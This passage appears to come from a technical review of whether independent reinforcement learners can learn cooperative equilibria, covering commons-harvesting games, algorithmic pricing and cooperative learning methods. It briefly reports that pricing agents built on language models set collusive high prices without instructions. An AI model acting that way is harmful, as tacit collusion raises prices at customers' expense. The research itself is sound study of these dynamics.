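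So the result is consistent with the theorem, under which greater patience makes more outcomes stable, including bad ones. But it is evidence against the common assumption that patient learners will cooperate.

Agents with a higher δ also defected more in Wolfpack, but this explanation does not apply there. Waiting for a partner before touching the prey is also an investment, so a more patient wolf should be more willing to wait. Leibo and colleagues give no reason for the result.

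### Twelve agents and one orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained twelve deep Q-learning agents to harvest a shared stock of apples. The networks, the exploration schedule and the default δ of 0.99 were the same as in Gathering. What differed was how apples grow back. The chance that an empty site regrows an apple at a given step depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it:

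| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| More than 4 | 10% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| None | 0 |

A site recovered in about 10 steps in a full patch and about 100 in a nearly empty one. A bare patch stayed bare until the map reset at the end of the 1,000-step episode. The agents again had a beam, which here removed anyone it hit from the game for 25 steps.

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. With twelve agents, individual returns said little about the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

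- *Efficiency* is the number of apples that the whole group collects per step.
- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when everyone collects the same amount.
- *Sustainability* is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a rush at the start gives much less.
- *Peace* is the average number of agents in play rather than in time-out.

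For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents began by moving at random and eating whatever apples they came across. This left enough for the stock to recover, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches. They also learned not to use the beam, because it gained them nothing.

The harvest then collapsed because the agents had become so good at finding apples that they picked them faster than the apples grew back. At the worst point, they stripped the map by about step 500 and collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had acted at random, which left all of them worse off.

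From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability rose again, eventually slightly exceeding their original levels. Peace fell throughout this recovery. The agents had learned that when apples are scarce, hitting a competitor leaves more for themselves, and they gradually began to do it when apples were more and more plentiful.

### Recovery by exclusion

The recovery happened because some agents were in time-out at any moment, which left few enough harvesting for the stock to support. The agents did not agree to hold back, although the recovery looks like cooperation if we consider only efficiency and sustainability.

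Consider a patch with one apple left and twelve empty sites within two squares of it. Each site regrows with a probability of 1% per step, so the patch yields about 0.12 new apples per step for as long as the last one stays. Let q be the probability per step that somebody else eats it. An agent that leaves it and eats only the new apples earns roughly

0.12 x / (1 − x), where x = δ(1 − q)

An agent earns 1 for eating the last apple. With a discount factor δ of 0.99, leaving the apple is better only if q, the chance per step that another agent takes it, is below about 9.8%. If eleven other agents each have a 1% chance per step of taking it, q is 10.5%, which is too high. With only five others, q is 4.9%, so leaving the apple is better. Making the agent more patient raises the limit on q only slightly, to 10.7% as δ approaches 1. This calculation favors leaving the apple, because it assumes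 that the agent that does so gets all the new apples.

Removing competitors therefore makes restraint worthwhile for whoever is left, as it was for the single agent on the small map. Perolat and colleagues tested this by letting only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out, harvested it sustainably and collected more than they did. The other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map.

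With the beam disabled for everyone, sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. If the agents had learned a norm of restraint, they should have kept to it without the beam.

The beam also could not have served as a punishment for greedy harvesting. Each agent sees all the others in the same colour and keeps no record of what any of them did, so it cannot identify the one that ate the last apple in a patch.

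Exclusion also increased inequality. On maps with walled regions, the group became more unequal when each region had a single entrance, because one agent could guard it. On one such map, where one region was more productive than the others, the other agents never caught up with the first one to learn to do this.

Perolat and colleagues also calculated how much an agent would gain by choosing a policy that tags over one that does not, depending on how many others chose each. By episode 3,000, tagging was better whatever the others did, so the equilibrium of this simplified game is for everyone to tag. The agents had ended up near an equilibrium that was poor for the group, which would have collected the most with seven players not tagging.

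### Independent learners in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on these games uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts an agent's action probabilities in small steps and learns only from fresh experience. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with deep Q-learning in the apple-harvesting game with five agents. The deep Q-learning agents went through the same collapse and recovery as in 2017, although the published curve comes from a single run. Independent PPO agents collapsed and never recovered, across a range of settings and even with prolonged training.

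Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO gets stuck because, once every agent is greedy, all its new experience comes from a map stripped of resources, whereas a deep Q-network still has older episodes in its replay buffer. They did not isolate this cause, but the comparison shows that the learning algorithm can change the outcome even when the game and rewards stay the same. Results for PPO are therefore only indirect evidence about Q-learners.

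Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, trained PPO agents in nine social dilemmas, first giving each agent only its own reward and then giving every agent the group's total reward. The group reward changes the agents' incentives, so those results serve here only to show what was achievable. The last column shows whether one defector among cooperators earns more than it would by cooperating, which Guo and colleagues tested by mixing agents trained on the group reward with agents trained on their own individual rewards.

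| Game | Return with own reward | Return with common reward | Does a lone defector gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 | No |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 338 | No |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 | No |
| Coins | 39 | 164 | No |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | Yes |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | Yes |

The Harvest games are versions of the orchard, and Harvest: Closed divides it into two rooms. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Agents that received only their own reward never cleaned enough to grow apples. In the main training runs, all the agents shared one policy network, so they were not fully independent.

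The most informative numbers for this question come from Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, because their agents shared no network and saw the whole map. They trained independent PPO agents in three games and tested each setting on eight fresh random seeds:

| Game | Players | Independent PPO | Agents that also value others' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | 5 | −0.3 | 17 |
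| Clean Up | 5 | 248 | 1,530 |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 211 | 744 |

In Escape Room, at least three of the five players must pull a lever at the same time to open a door. Each player who pulls it loses 1, and the open door gives a reward of 10 to each player standing at it. Independent learners never learned to pull the lever, although the best possible total return per episode is 17. In Commons Harvest, they ate their apples at step 46 on average in a 1,000-step episode, so they stripped the map almost at once.

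Incentives don't seem to explain the whole shortfall in Commons Harvest. In one control run, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents on a rescaled version of their own reward, with no information about anyone else. The group's return rose from 211 to 302, and the average harvest came at step 108 instead of step 46. These agents were as selfish as before, so part of the difference must come from how well the algorithm learns.

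### Do these games meet the theorem's conditions?

None of these games matches the setting of Dutta's theorem:

| The theorem assumes | The agents in the 2017 experiments |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees the state and all past actions | Each sees only the area around itself |
| Play has no known end | Each episode ends after 1,000 steps |
| The starting state makes no difference to long-run possibilities | A bare patch in the orchard never regrows within an episode |
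| δ is as high as the target payoffs require | δ is fixed, at 0.99 by default |
| Policies can respond to the whole history | Policies respond only to the current view |

Fudenberg and Yamamoto's version of the theorem allows imperfect observation but relies on a public signal. Here each agent has a private view, so that version does not apply either. This mismatch may not matter much in practice, because independent learners still stripped the orchard when Mohamed and colleagues gave them the full map.

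**Finite episodes.** A known last step can make cooperation unravel from the end, as in the donation game. But players must know how close the end is for this to happen, and the agents' observations in the 2017 experiments don't include a clock. At δ = 0.99, the end also matters little for most of the episode, since a reward 300 steps away is discounted to about 5% of its value. Escape Room is different because its episodes last at most five steps.

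In Munoz de Cote and Littman's repeated rounds, threats that carry over from one round to the next support cooperation. The deep Q-learning agents also play thousands of episodes together, but the resets between episodes rule out such threats, because each agent maximises its reward within a single episode and carries no record into the next.

Gathering has no irreversible losses, because apples and removed players always come back. In the orchard, once the whole map is bare, nobody can earn anything until the reset, so the feasible payoffs depend on the state and Dutta's first condition fails. This removes the theorem's guarantee but does not rule out cooperation. In the donation game, for example, helping in the good state is still an equilibrium for δ above 1/3 when the poor state is permanent. The threat of a permanent loss can even discourage greed, as long as one greedy player can cause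 the loss alone.

The theorem's cooperative result holds only when δ is above some threshold, and neither 2017 study calculates that threshold. With a δ of 0.99, an agent at the start of an episode gives everything after step 500 less than 1% of the total weight. The efficiency measure weights every step equally, so a collapse at step 500 can sharply lower measured efficiency while hardly affecting what the agents were trained to maximise from the first step. Low patience is not the whole explanation, however, because a single agent with the same default δ learned to look after its apples.

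The most serious mismatch with the theorem is that these agents have no memory. The theorem's proof has players respond to past deviations, but these agents can respond only to what is in view. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, policies without memory can sustain only defection. A map, however, stores some information about the past, as the state does in the donation game. For example, a bare patch shows that somebody took too much, but not who did.

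Giving agents a memory is not enough to make them cooperate. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight large language models in an orchard with hidden rules for rewards and regrowth. Teams of five copies of a model played five trials on the same map and kept written notes from one trial to the next. They could have used these notes to adopt a policy that responds to past behaviour, but every team eventually exhausted the apples. Even the strongest model did so after discussing the dilemma explicitly in its notes. However, these models did not learn by updating value estimates as Q-learners do, and five trials gave them little time to establish a norm.

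### Which failures count against learnability?

Agents' failure to cooperate is evidence about learning only if a cooperative outcome would have been stable for the kind of policy they could learn. Otherwise, they could not have kept cooperating even if they had learned to.

By this test, the fighting in Gathering does not count wherever the payoff matrix is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking is the better policy there whether the rival is peaceful or aggressive, and the aggressive agents had learned it. A player without memory cannot make its own peacefulness depend on the other's. The effect of δ does not count either, since it shows how patience changes the value of an attack that nobody will punish.

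In Escape Room, an even clearer case, an agent that pulls the lever loses 1 in reward and benefits only others, so a selfish agent without a memory of earlier episodes has no reason to pull it. Five players who remembered earlier episodes could take turns at the lever and average 3.4 each per episode. The folk theorem is about arrangements like this, but the agents could not represent them. Similarly, in Clean Up, a lone defector gains when enough others clean.

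In the orchard, by contrast, holding back is the better choice if everyone else does, because q is then close to zero in the last-apple calculation. This requires no memory or punishment. The results for Harvest: Open also show that a lone defector among cooperators does worse than it would by joining them. Restraint by everyone therefore appears to be stable, like hunting stag in a stag hunt, yet independent learners earned about a sixth of the return of the common-reward agents. This does count against learnability, and the cause is probably a small basin of attraction. In that version of the orchard, an empty site with one apple nearby has only a 0.1% chance of regrowing per step. At δ = 0.99, leaving the last apple is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone else takes it is below about 0.2% per step. Agents that are still exploring will exceed that almost all the time.

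One weakness of this evidence is that the test for a lone defector compares only two trained policies. In Coins, a player earns 1 for picking up any coin, and the partner loses 2 if the coin was theirs. A player should therefore score higher by taking the partner's coins as well, yet the trained defectors did worse among cooperators than cooperators did. Perhaps they were simply less skilled at playing with cooperators. In the orchard, a more careful defector that took slightly more than its share and never the last apple might also beat the cooperative policy. Establishing that restraint is an equilibrium would require freezing the cooperators' policies and training a new selfish agent against them, with enough experience to find its best reply.

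## Do pricing algorithms show that Q-learners can find cooperative equilibria?

Pricing simulations show that independent Q-learners can reach payoffs well above the one-shot equilibrium from an ordinary start. Researchers still dispute whether the learned policies form an equilibrium. The agents set prices for competing firms, so cooperation means high prices, which benefit the firms at their customers' expense. Unlike the apple orchard games, these are small enough for researchers to calculate an exact best reply to each learned policy.

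### The simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment in every period. At prices p₁ and p₂, firm i sells

q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

Each unit costs 1 to make, so the firm earns (p_i − 1)q_i. The incentives resemble those of a prisoner's dilemma:

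| Prices | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| Both charge the one-shot equilibrium price, 1.473 | 0.223 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.925 | 0.337 each |
| One charges 1.925 and the other its best reply, about 1.66 | 0.200 and 0.412 |

The firms could sustain the monopoly price for δ above about 0.4 by threatening to return to the equilibrium price forever after any cut. The agents had a δ of 0.95.

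Each agent chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the equilibrium price to just above the monopoly price. It remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so its Q-table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry started at the value of charging its price against a rival that picks prices at random. Calvano and colleagues tried learning rates α from 0.025 to 0.25 and reduced exploration over time as ε = e^(−βt), with β no higher than 0.00002. They stopped a session once neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. With α and β in the middle of their ranges, sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average.

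They measured success by the *profit gain*, which is 0% if the firms earn the one-shot equilibrium profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. Across all the settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. Most of their further tests used α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, a β small enough for random exploration alone to visit every table entry about 20 times. With these values, the average gain over 1,000 sessions was 85%.

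### A forced price cut

High profits alone do not show that the agents learned to punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing one agent in pairs that had finished learning to undercut the other for one period. Both agents then followed their learned policies.

When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival responded by cutting its own. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54. The two prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that made the forced cut earned a lower discounted profit than if it had left its price alone.

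Because the punishment ends, this looks more like win-stay, lose-shift than grim trigger, which Calvano and colleagues never observed.

Two control experiments also suggest that the agents responded to the incentives of a repeated game. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Agents without memory, which cannot punish, gained only slightly more than rounding prices to the grid would explain.

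Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the forced cut with 1,024 newly trained pairs and confirmed the pattern. They then forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, which should have benefited its rival. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price anyway, and prices then recovered as before. They credit Epivent and Lambin with finding this first. In 914 of the pairs, the learned policies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 states, so prices in those pairs would have recovered from any disturbance.

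Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents had not learned a punishment scheme. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) also argues that a firm should normally accommodate a rival's price rise, not punish it.

However, these two observations are compatible with a genuine equilibrium. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also defect after a mismatch, whichever of them caused it, and return to mutual help from any record. Their policies are still a strict equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

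The same problem affects a test in which researchers pair agents from different training sessions. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% when agents were paired with new partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who switched learning off, found a similar drop in the average price, from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price. If both firms charge the same price, those figures correspond to profit gains of about 86% and 21%.

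But two players who have each learned a different equilibrium would also fail to coordinate, because policies from one equilibrium need not work with those from another. When Calvano and colleagues let the new pairs keep learning, the pairs recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### Is each policy a best reply?

A more decisive test is to hold one agent's policy fixed and calculate the most that the other could earn against it.

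Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their sessions, both agents were playing best replies at the prices they reached. Across all sessions, agents missed out on only 0.2% of the available profit. Their policies were rarely best replies in all 225 states, so the agents seldom found the subgame-perfect equilibria that the folk theorem describes.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much larger gaps. They held each agent's rival fixed, which made the agent's problem a Markov decision process, and solved that process exactly. An agent could raise its discounted profit by 17.5% on average by switching to a best reply, and both agents were already playing best replies in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Their training differed from the original in some respects, including that it always ran for two million steps. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average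 gain from switching was still 10.4%.

The gap between 0.2% and 10.4% is too large for small changes in training to explain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suspect that the original test considered only a single departure, after which the agent returned to its learned policy. An agent can pass that test without playing a best reply.

Suppose two agents play a repeated donation game with a benefit of 1.5, a cost of 1 and δ = 0.95. One agent always helps, and its partner plays win-stay, lose-shift. If the agent defects once and then goes back to always helping, the partner defects forever and the agent loses 1 at every later step. If the agent defects twice before helping again, it earns 1.5 and then 0, after which both players help as before. Helping at those two steps would have earned it 0.5 each time, a discounted total of 0.975, so the agent gains by defecting twice even though it would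 lose by defecting once.

Calvano and colleagues' published description of the original test leaves unclear which calculation they made. They cite the equation for optimal Q-values, which assumes the best possible continuation, but they call the resulting system linear, which is true only if the continuation is fixed. Someone could resolve this by calculating exact best replies for the original sessions.

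The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that the agents' policies usually make a one-period price cut unprofitable. A rival that knew a policy in full could often exploit it, though a fixed policy is easier to exploit than a Q-learner, which would eventually respond.

### High prices without memory

Agents can also cooperate when they cannot punish each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies memoryless Q-learners in a game where two players each have $2 and choose whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Each player always earns more by keeping the money, but when g is large, the agents invest most of the time.

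This is the pseudo-equilibrium from the one-state donation game, with a cost of 2 − g and a benefit of g, so the same limit on exploration applies.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the same mechanism can keep prices high. The cooperation disappears if agents update every action at the same rate (*synchronous updating*).

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had seen this effect in pricing simulations. Their agents charged high prices when they learned only from the price they had set, but nearly competitive prices when they also estimated what every other price would have earned. Those estimates require some knowledge of demand, so better-informed agents may cooperate less.

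Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the agents in those simulations tried new prices mechanically, whereas agents that explore at random learn genuine collusion. The distinction may be less sharp, because random exploration makes the agents' early estimates optimistic. Both agents begin by choosing random prices, which earn more on average than the equilibrium price. When Calvano and colleagues instead made the agents optimistic by starting them with large, equal values, and switched off random exploration, the agents learned to collude almost perfectly.

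Slow learning may also explain some high prices. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) studies memoryless agents in games where the firm with the lower price takes the whole market. If the agents never stop exploring, the share of time they spend at the one-shot equilibrium approaches 100% as the exploration rate approaches zero. But the time they take to reach it grows faster than exponentially with δ.

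The delay comes from the way Q-learning values actions. Suppose an agent explores an unprofitably low price while it values its usual high price at 10. The update credits the low price with its small immediate profit plus δ times 10, which overvalues the low price. The agents may then undercut each other for a while, until their estimates for the low prices fall and they return to high ones. Later exploration raises those estimates again. Xu and Zhao found that agents reached the equilibrium in a manageable time if at least one of them did not explore unprofitable prices.

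This weakens one of the two control experiments. The folk theorem would lead us to expect profits to rise with δ, but slow learning can produce the same pattern. The other control is harder to dismiss, because agents without memory gained little in the market that Calvano and colleagues studied. *Learned Collusion* (2023) attributes the contrast with Banchio and Mantegazza to exploration, which fades in one case and continues in the other. Whatever the agents with memory learned, their high profits seem to have depended on responding to past prices.

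Xu and Zhao's result does not contradict the theorem of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, which concerns agents that have memory and start close to a strict equilibrium.

### When firms choose how much to explore

A firm might try to exploit its rival by changing how its own software learns. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) analyses a game in which two players each choose a constant exploration rate for a memoryless Q-learner and then receive its long-run average payoff. The Q-learners repeatedly play a social dilemma, such as a prisoner's dilemma or a pricing game.

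Conjeaud proves that both players earn more than the one-shot equilibrium payoff in every equilibrium of this larger game, because a player can always secure more by choosing not to explore. For example, in the one-state donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, if one agent explores with ε = 0.1 and the other never explores, both learn to prefer defection. The exploring agent still helps by accident on 5% of steps, so it averages −0.05 while the other averages 0.15. If neither explores, both must still average more than the one-shot payoff of 0. So neither player would accept 0.

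In Conjeaud's simulations, the players chose to explore more than was good for them jointly. An agent that explores more learns sooner that defection is profitable, and it can exploit a slower partner until the partner learns this too. This competition reduces cooperation but does not eliminate it.

These are equilibria in the choice of exploration rates. The agents' resulting actions need not be best replies to each other, and a real firm could also replace Q-learning with another method. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that the choice of software itself matters, because a firm that deploys an algorithm commits to how it will respond to its rival. On this view, high prices can arise without threats or a failure to optimise.

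### Deep learning and language models

Neural networks can learn faster than a Q-table because they generalise across similar prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor–critic agents in the same market. These agents can pick any price within a range, not just those on a grid. Each agent saw only the market prices and its own profits.

In some runs, the agents reached high prices within 50,000 periods. If each period lasts an hour, 50,000 periods take about six years and a million take more than a century. But the average profit gain was about 30%, less than the 40% that random pricing would have produced.

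At the end of training, 36% of the one-period price cuts that Frick tested were unprofitable. The share had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, so this percentage alone doesn't show that agents were learning to punish. The price paths are more informative. When a cut was unprofitable, rivals punished it briefly and then gradually raised their prices again. In one run that Frick examined closely, the agents forgave small cuts, but a large cut left both near the one-shot equilibrium price. Because this response depends on what the other agent did, it is stronger evidence of punishment than a return to the same prices from every state.

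Frick also repeated the price cut for five periods. Of the deviations that had been unprofitable for one period, 83% were still unprofitable. This is a stricter test than a single cut, but it doesn't cover every possible plan.

PPO agents learned fastest in this market, producing profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, but their cooperation was the least like an equilibrium. They charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so a rival could have undercut them without punishment.

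*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that pricing agents built on large language models also quickly set high prices without instructions to collude, and that small changes to the wording of their prompts affected how high the prices went. Concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. These agents draw on information about markets from their training text and do not build up a table of values by trial and error, so their behaviour is weak evidence about independent Q-learning.

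Most of these experiments pair identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds in a pricing model that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the less patient agent has more reason to undercut.

### From pricing to richer stochastic games

The original pricing game is a repeated game. The agents' policies use the last two prices as a state, but these prices do not affect demand, costs or what the firms can earn in future. So the agents do not have to learn how to restore a damaged resource while also learning how to respond to each other.

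Calvano and colleagues tested several more complicated markets:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Large random shifts in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

The last market is the closest to a stochastic game with changing physical conditions, because the number of active firms is part of the state. Both agents played best replies in fewer than 10% of sessions, down from about half in the original market, and many price cuts became profitable. This is still an easy case, because the firm's arrivals and departures did not depend on anyone's prices, and each stretch in or out of the market lasted 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, which gave the agents time to adjust.

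Cooperation may also depend on having few prices to choose from. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the training length at two million steps and increased the number of prices from 15 to 100. The average price fell from 0.64 to 0.24 on their scale. A price of 0.24 is equivalent to a profit gain of roughly 37% if both firms charge it. Calvano and colleagues found a smaller drop. Both drops may have occurred because adding prices enlarges each agent's table, so the same amount of exploration provides less experience of each entry. The table has 3,375 entries with 15 prices and a million with 100.

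Adding a resource makes the table even larger. If 15 levels of fishing effort replaced the 15 prices and the fish stock had 20 levels, each of two agents with one period of memory would need a table of 67,500 entries. The agents would also have less control over which entries they visited, since they could learn about a healthy stock only while it was healthy. Early random fishing might deplete the stock before they had learned anything about conserving it. Prices in the simulated market can always go back up after a price war, so agents there can make the same mistake thousands of times and still learn to cooperate.

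## Which changes to the agents make cooperation learnable?

Agents more often learn to cooperate if designers train them together, fix their learning algorithm in advance, let them anticipate each other's learning, give them more varied partners, or change what they are rewarded for. All of these changes except more varied partners make the agents less independent. Much of the resulting cooperation also breaks down when an agent is paired with one that learned by a different method.

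### Learning to cooperate before the game starts

The proof of the folk theorem assumes that the players already have a cooperative plan and a punishment. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) have agents learn both in advance. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), trains two pairs of policies by self-play. Players in one pair maximise the sum of both players' rewards and learn to cooperate, while players in the other each maximise only their own reward and learn to defect. The cooperative pair is easier to train because two players with the same goal amount to a single learner.

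The amTFT agent then plays one game with an unknown partner:

1. It begins with the cooperative policy.
2. After each step, it estimates how much the partner gained by not taking the cooperative action, assuming that both cooperate from then on. It does so by simulating the rest of the game with each action.
3. It adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for k steps, where k is large enough for the partner to lose more than it gained.
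4. It resets the total to zero and goes back to cooperating.

In the one-state donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a partner gains 1 by defecting. It then loses 2 in each step of mutual defection, so k = 1 is enough when δ is above 1/2.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that even a fully informed partner does best to cooperate whenever an exact version of the agent is cooperating. The main condition is that in every state

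V(both cooperate) − V(both defect) > d*/δ

where V is the partner's long-run value and d* is the most it can gain from a single deviation. In the one-state donation game this means δ > 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. The theorem also assumes that defecting is a best reply during a punishment of any length, and that cooperative policies are interchangeable. The second assumption excludes games in which the players first have to agree on who gets the better role.

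They tested the method in Coins, where each player is tempted to take the other's coins. The table compares four kinds of agent.

| Agent | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against a defector, relative to defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
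| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Grim trigger failed because it treated any unexpected action as a defection, and a partner can walk to a coin in many harmless ways. amTFT tolerates these variations because the partner gains nothing from them. The results were similar in a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scores a point gains 1 and the opponent loses 2.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze each agent in Coins and trained a new, selfish deep learner against it. Against a partner that always cooperated, the learner took every coin. Against amTFT, it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than two selfish learners do. Ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to find the cooperative reply because the partner was frozen, but the researchers had already chosen the equilibrium by building that partner.

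amTFT can still do badly with a partner that doesn't maximise its reward, because it reacts to what the partner gains and not to what it loses itself. In the two-state donation game at δ = 0.9, a player who defects once and then cooperates ends up 0.8 worse off. The estimated gain is therefore never positive, and an amTFT agent would keep helping a partner that always defects, losing 1 at every step. Two amTFT agents can also get stuck retaliating. With a threshold of zero and one-step punishments, a single accidental defection in the one-state game would set them taking turns to punish each other, like two tit-for-tat players.

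### Agreeing on a learning algorithm

amTFT needs a simulator and a period of joint training. If the game is unknown until the agents are in it, they have to learn while they play, and a designer might profit by deploying a different learning algorithm from everyone else.

In 2003, Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed treating the algorithm itself as the player's strategy. Learning algorithms form a *learning equilibrium* for a class of games if, in every game of the class, no player can raise its long-run payoff by switching to any other algorithm. Conjeaud's game uses the same idea, but players choose only the exploration rates of their Q-learners.

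It is fairly easy to design agents that learn to cooperate in a repeated game with one state and fixed payoffs. The agents try every joint action, work out the payoff table, and then play a cooperative equilibrium with punishments. With many states, they may never finish exploring, so they have to enforce cooperation while they are still learning.

Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, construct a learning equilibrium for symmetric stochastic games that the players repeat in rounds. Each agent sees everyone's actions and rewards and learns Q-values for three purposes:

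- the joint plan with the highest total reward
- the harshest punishment for each player
- the most that each player could earn by defecting while the others cooperate

The agents follow the joint plan and rotate the roles between rounds, so everyone earns the same on average. If a player departs from the plan, the others punish it for K rounds, where

K = (V_d − V_c)/(V_c − V_r), rounded up

V_d is the defector's payoff from a round of defecting, V_c its payoff from cooperating and V_r its payoff under punishment. With this K, the defector earns no more on average from one round of defection and K rounds of punishment than from steady cooperation. In the one-state donation game, with one step per round, K is (3 − 2)/(2 − 0) = 1/2, rounded up to 1.

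Exploration is a problem because a random action looks like a defection to the other agents. Jacq and colleagues solve this by giving all the agents the same random seed, so that each agent can detect when the others are exploring. They also assume that only one player deviates at a time.

In tests on small matrix and grid games, neither a selfish Q-learner nor a policy-gradient learner earned more against this algorithm than a copy of the algorithm did. In a game where three players can share a cake or try to grab half of it, a Q-learner facing two of these agents learned to share. So an ordinary Q-learner can learn to cooperate if its partners are already committed to enforcing cooperation. But a cooperative partner that explores on its own schedule would look like a defector, and the others would punish it.

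Clifton and Riché's 2020 working draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, drops the symmetry requirement. The agents' designers agree in advance on a *welfare function*, which combines the players' payoffs into one number, and every agent learns to maximise it. Play is divided into blocks. If an agent's partner departs from the agreed algorithm in one block, the agent spends the next block learning and carrying out a punishment, then returns to cooperation.

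Clifton and Riché prove that this is a learning equilibrium for two players who care about their long-run average payoffs. The proof assumes that each agent can check that every action of its partner follows from the agreed algorithm. It also assumes that the influence of the starting state fades at a steady rate under every pair of policies. The second assumption excludes a fishery that never recovers. It even excludes the two-state donation game if both players can help in A and defect in B, since they would then stay forever in whichever state they started in. Clifton and Riché consider the second assumption perhaps the biggest obstacle to using their framework for real agents.

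In practice, an agent usually can't inspect its partner's algorithm. Clifton and Riché's experimental agents therefore use a statistical test of whether the partner's recent actions fit a cooperative learner better than an unrestricted model. Two such agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Coins. Against an ordinary selfish learner, they ended up in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, while in Coins they successfully punished the selfish learner but earned very little themselves. The test could also misclassify a cooperator as a defector if the cooperator took a different, equally good route to a coin, so Clifton and Riché had to keep the policies fairly random.

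#### Which welfare function?

Two designers who want cooperation may still disagree about what it means. Suppose their agents must settle on one of two joint plans, with payoffs of (5, 1) and (2.5, 2.5), and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first plan has the higher total payoff, 6 against 5. Nash welfare, a standard measure from bargaining theory, multiplies the players' gains over disagreement, so it is higher for the second plan, 6.25 against 5. An agent that maximises the total and an agent that maximises Nash welfare would each treat the other as a defector and punish it.

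Jacq and colleagues avoid this problem because their games are symmetric and so have an obvious fair target. In other games, designers have to choose among the folk theorem's many equilibria before their agents start learning. Designers may also have a reason to misreport their agents' rewards, since the reported rewards determine which plan maximises welfare.

### Anticipating the partner's learning

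In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses its behaviour partly to influence how its partner learns, whereas an independent learner assumes that its partner's policy is fixed.

The first well-known method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent calculates how its policy will change its partner's next update, and takes into account how that change will affect its own reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which two Q-learners can't maintain. But *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) points out that LOLA has to know the partner's learning rule, relies on noisy second derivatives and looks only one update ahead.

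A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, needs no second derivatives. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use it to train language models. An action's *advantage* for a player is how much better the player does after it than it would on average from that state. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment replaces that with

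A¹_t + βδ A²_t Σ_{k<t} δ^(t−k) A¹_k

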